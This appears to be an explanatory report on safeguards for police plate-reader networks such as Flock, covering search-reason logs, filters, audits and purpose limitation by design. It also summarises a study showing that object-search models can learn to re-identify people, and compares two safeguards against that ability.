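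Encryption can make permissions harder to bypass. With attribute-based encryption, which Pape and colleagues use to enforce purpose limitation, a key opens a record only if its holder has the right attributes, such as a particular job or employer. A town could encrypt its plate records so that only members of its own auto-theft unit could read them. An outside agency that obtained a copy of the database could not read those records without a key.

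This protection depends on sound decisions about who gets a key. An attribute also describes the officer, whose reasons for searching may change each time. A member of the auto-theft unit could still use a valid key to track a former partner, or read the results to an ICE agent over the phone. Pape and colleagues tested their design with an app that helps drivers find nearby restaurants and fuel stations, so it is unclear how well the design would work for a police force.

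### Search reasons and audit logs

Software can't detect why an officer is searching, so many systems require the officer to enter a reason. On Flock's network, these entries are often useless. According to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025), Maass of EFF described a nationwide audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. In about 14.5% of them, or roughly 1.65 million, the only reason entered was the word "investigation", and in another 22,743 it was only dots.

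The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, entered "investigation" or a variant of it, with no other detail, for more than 6,700 searches in 19 months. Its staff entered just "f" 806 times. The department wouldn't explain such terms because some of the investigations were still active. The case-number column in the log it released was blank.

Vague entries in a search log prevent a reviewer from telling a murder inquiry from an officer stalking someone. They don't prove that the searches were improper, since a busy officer may see the form as a formality. The ACLU of Oregon says that 75% of Flock's police customers share their records nationally. Each of these customers therefore receives a log full of searches by outside agencies and has little means of checking them.

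Logs are still worth keeping because some officers record their real reasons for a search. The Waukesha County log included 62 searches connected with evictions. A department spokesman said that deputies wanted to know whether former tenants were nearby, because evictions can turn dangerous. The safety concern is reasonable, but few residents would have expected police to use the cameras for this. EFF also found that police had run searches to check whether pupils lived in a school's area and to vet applicants for government jobs.

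A log can also lead to changes if somebody reads it. An officer in the Waukesha city police department had entered only a full stop as the reason for nearly 400 searches. The department gave the officer extra training, but only after the Wisconsin Examiner asked about the entries.

#### Flock's filters

In June 2025 Flock Safety began using search reasons to block searches as well as to record them. It started in Illinois, where the company says it has also cut off 47 agencies that searched for prohibited reasons after promising to follow state law. It later offered filters to police across the country. The company says that if an officer enters a reason associated with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search leaves out any network that has the filter turned on.

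These filters stop only officers who admit to a prohibited reason. According to the ACLU, officers quickly realised that the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. Flock Safety says that in December 2025 it began requiring officers to choose an offence from a list. This prevents nonsense entries, but officers can still choose an offence that isn't the real reason for their search.

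The filters may miss some searches even when officers openly state the reason. Gadget Review's *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards* reports that 163 immigration-related searches reached cameras in Cleveland, Ohio, between 28 December 2025 and 27 January 2026, weeks after the city had supposedly turned on its filter. Some of the entries mentioned "I.C.E.", which a filter looking for "ICE" might have missed.

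Flock was also removing details from its logs. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes a December 2025 company email saying that the logs customers receive of outside searches would no longer include the officer's name, the plate or the typed reason. Flock said this would protect active investigations and officers' safety. Disclosure was a real problem, because police had released logs with the plates still visible, which let readers connect a particular car with a reason such as "drug trafficking".

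Flock could have hidden the plates and names but still shown each town the reasons outside officers typed when searching its cameras. Those reasons exposed the immigration searches in Danville's log and the Texas abortion search. Now that Flock has removed the reasons, similar searches will be harder to discover.

#### Case numbers and automatic checks

By the end of 2026, Flock will require a case number for every police search. Officers can omit the number in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for an administrator to review. Police customers will also have to use Audit Assistance, software that looks for abnormal search activity, and Flock will suspend a flagged user's access until an administrator reviews the activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that about a third of Flock's 7,000 law enforcement agencies had used the tool voluntarily.

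A case number is better than a typed reason because a reviewer can compare it with the department's files. It would be better still if the software confirmed that the case existed and that the officer was working on it. Otherwise, an officer could enter the number of an unrelated case. Requiring a case number also doesn't stop searches on ICE's behalf that a department approves of, since the department can open a case for them.

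Flock is also introducing a filter that lets a city choose which offences other agencies may search its cameras for. A city could allow searches for stolen cars and missing people but block those for immigration enforcement. This gives councils a more precise choice than sharing or not sharing, but it depends on outside officers stating the offence honestly.

Langley wrote that reviews prompted by Audit Assistance had been associated with several arrests of officers. The ACLU replies that the tool has had no independent evaluation, and that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, the public can't tell whether it catches 95% of them or 5%. Someone also has to act on the tool's warnings. The Institute for Justice (2026) says its lawsuit against Norfolk showed that audits are ineffective when those responsible for them are short-staffed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* calls accountability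 processes without meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards", and the term would apply to audits that nobody has time to read.

### Purpose limitation by design

A more ambitious approach is to define a system's purpose before anyone builds it. In *Purpose Limitation by Design* (2020), Emanuilov, Fantin, Marquenie and Vogiatzoglou propose this for predictive policing software, which estimates where crimes will happen or who may commit them. Developers and police would first agree on what data the tool needs. The software would then restrict the types of data it uses, where those data come from and the types of crime it covers. If a new use might be incompatible with the stated purpose, the system would pause until people had assessed that use. Anyone who wanted to give the system a new purpose would have to repeat the review, and a purchase contract could make this compulsory.

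A council could apply the idea to plate readers by having the software accept hotlist entries only from the police file of stolen cars. An administrator who wanted to add immigration records would need the council's approval before the system would load them. Flock's current menu only requires the administrator to select a topic.

Kornweitz objects that pausing a system can harm people who depend on it, such as those who can't get documents until it processes their data. Designers could avoid much of this harm by pausing only the new use and letting the original service continue.

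Kornweitz argues more broadly that function creep happens precisely because people believe design can control how a system is used. In Cleveland, for example, residents who hear that a filter blocks immigration searches may stop asking whether it works. This criticism applies more to filters that rely on the reasons officers give for searches, which may be dishonest, than to deletion, which protects drivers from later searches whether or not officers are honest.

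The proposal also conflicts with what police want from their software. *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing* points out that one of the main reasons police adopt data-driven methods is to combine and reuse data, which purpose limitation restricts. Their suppliers therefore have little commercial reason to build strict limits. They can also remove a limit in a later update unless the contract forbids it.

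Researchers have also paid little attention to building limits on purpose into technology. Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies on building privacy into software, and none was mainly about data minimisation and purpose limitation.

### Models that learn to recognise people without being taught

Purpose limitation by design assumes that designers know what their system can do. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, found that this assumption can be wrong for software that searches video for objects. A detective gives such software a picture of a particular car or bag to find in hours of footage. The software isolates each object in the footage, converts it into an embedding, stores the embedding in a searchable index, and ranks the stored objects by their similarity to the picture.

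A police force that didn't want to track people might choose a model trained only on objects. To find out whether this would work, the researchers trained models on two sets of about 93,000 images from YouTube videos. One set showed 3,308 subjects, of which 1,792 were people. The other showed 3,304 objects and no people. They trained both models to produce similar embeddings for images of the same subject and different ones for images of different subjects. They then tested whether each model could find the same person in other images.

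They measured this with mean average precision. For each search, the software ranks all the images from most to least similar. At each correct image, the researchers calculate what share of the results so far is correct, and they average these shares. For example, if the two correct images are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75, or 75 on a scale of 100. The final score is the mean of these averages over all searches. A score of 100 means every correct image ranked above every wrong one. Because the score measures ranking, a 75 doesn't mean the software identified 75% of people.

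| Model and test images | Score when trained with people | Score when trained without people |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP, YouTube videos | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| CLIP trained from scratch, YouTube videos | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Pretrained CLIP, CUHK03 surveillance-style images | 34.7 | 33.8 |
| Pretrained CLIP, Market-1501 surveillance-style images | 26.3 | 23.5 |

Removing people from the training images made hardly any difference. Three other models gave similar results on the YouTube images, scoring 80.0 to 87.2 without people and 82.6 to 89.7 with them.

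The result for pretrained CLIP, a widely used image model, may reflect its earlier training, because its developers had already trained it on captioned pictures from the internet, many of which show people. The researchers therefore also trained the same kind of model from scratch, so that one version was never trained on pictures of people. That version still scored 78.4, only 1.3 points below the version trained with people.

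Pretraining helps, since the pretrained model scored higher, but pretrained CLIP scored only 68.3 at finding people before the researchers trained it further. Training it to distinguish objects, with no people among them, raised the score to 86.8, probably because the visual features that distinguish objects also distinguish people. Researchers call it overlearning when a model acquires abilities beyond those its developers trained it for.

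The scores were much lower on CUHK03 and Market-1501, two collections of low-resolution images like those from security cameras. This is probably partly because the YouTube images of each person come from the same clip, in which clothes and lighting change little. A score of 23.5 or 33.8 is far too low to identify a suspect reliably, but the software could still give a detective a list of possible sightings to check. The experiment assumed that the software had isolated each person perfectly, so results from real footage could be worse.

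#### Two safeguards

The researchers tested two ways to suppress the ability. One, index exclusion, uses a separate program to detect people in the footage and keeps their embeddings out of the searchable index. The model can still distinguish people, but a search can't return anyone left out of the index.

Confusion loss changes the model itself. Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. The researchers added a penalty for pictures of people that the model finds too similar:

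*L* = *L*(search) + λ × *L*(confusion)

*L*(confusion) = (1/γ) × log(1 + Σ exp(γ(*s* − *m*)))

Here *s* is the similarity between the embeddings of two pictures of people, and the sum covers every pair whose similarity exceeds a margin *m*. γ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the most similar pairs, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary search performance. Training reduces the penalty by spreading out the embeddings of people, so that two pictures of the same person no longer have similar embeddings. This requires training images of people, which a developer might have left out to protect privacy.

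| Safeguard | Finding the same person | Finding the same object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 89.9 |
| Index exclusion | 4.4 | 89.0 |
| Confusion loss | 10.6 | 82.8 |
| Both | 1.7 | 82.0 |

The safeguards are incomplete, because searches can still find some people and the protection may be weaker for some groups than for others.

Index exclusion removes most of the ability to find people and lowers the object search score by only 0.9 points. Adding confusion loss lowers the person score by another 2.7 points but also lowers the object score by another seven, which could mean missing a weapon or a getaway car. A police force might therefore prefer to use index exclusion alone. However, the force could later turn index exclusion off, whereas reversing confusion loss would require changing the model.

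Police already have a use for such an ability. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that departments had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people by description, such as "person on skateboard". Flock gave officers this search feature, so this isn't an example of overlearning, but it suggests that detectives would probably use an object search tool to find people if they discovered that it could.

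#### Is it biometric identification?

European law is unclear on how to treat a model with this ability. Images of people in surveillance footage are personal data, so the Law Enforcement Directive applies when police run the model on them, even if its training images showed no people. The directive gives stronger protection to biometric data, which it defines as data about characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking, that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. But an object search model may match people by a combination of clothes, bags and body shape, none of which is unique and some of which change every day. It is often impossible to tell which features produced a particular match.

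Nguyen and colleagues think such searches probably don't count as biometric identification. The tool might therefore avoid the AI Act's rules for high-risk biometric systems, even if police used it to follow someone from camera to camera. A broader definition would close this gap, but it could treat almost any AI search for a person's image as biometric, including a search for somebody in a red coat. Nguyen and colleagues also think the directive's limits on automated decisions are unlikely to apply, because detectives would normally combine a match with other evidence before acting on it.

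The researchers call the new ability an example of function creep. An ability that nobody uses is more accurately a risk of function creep, but the risk is hard to manage if the buyer doesn't know about it. The researchers recommend testing for such abilities before a system goes on sale and monitoring it afterwards. A police force could run a simple version of this test before buying object search software, by filming volunteers on several cameras and checking whether the software can find them again.
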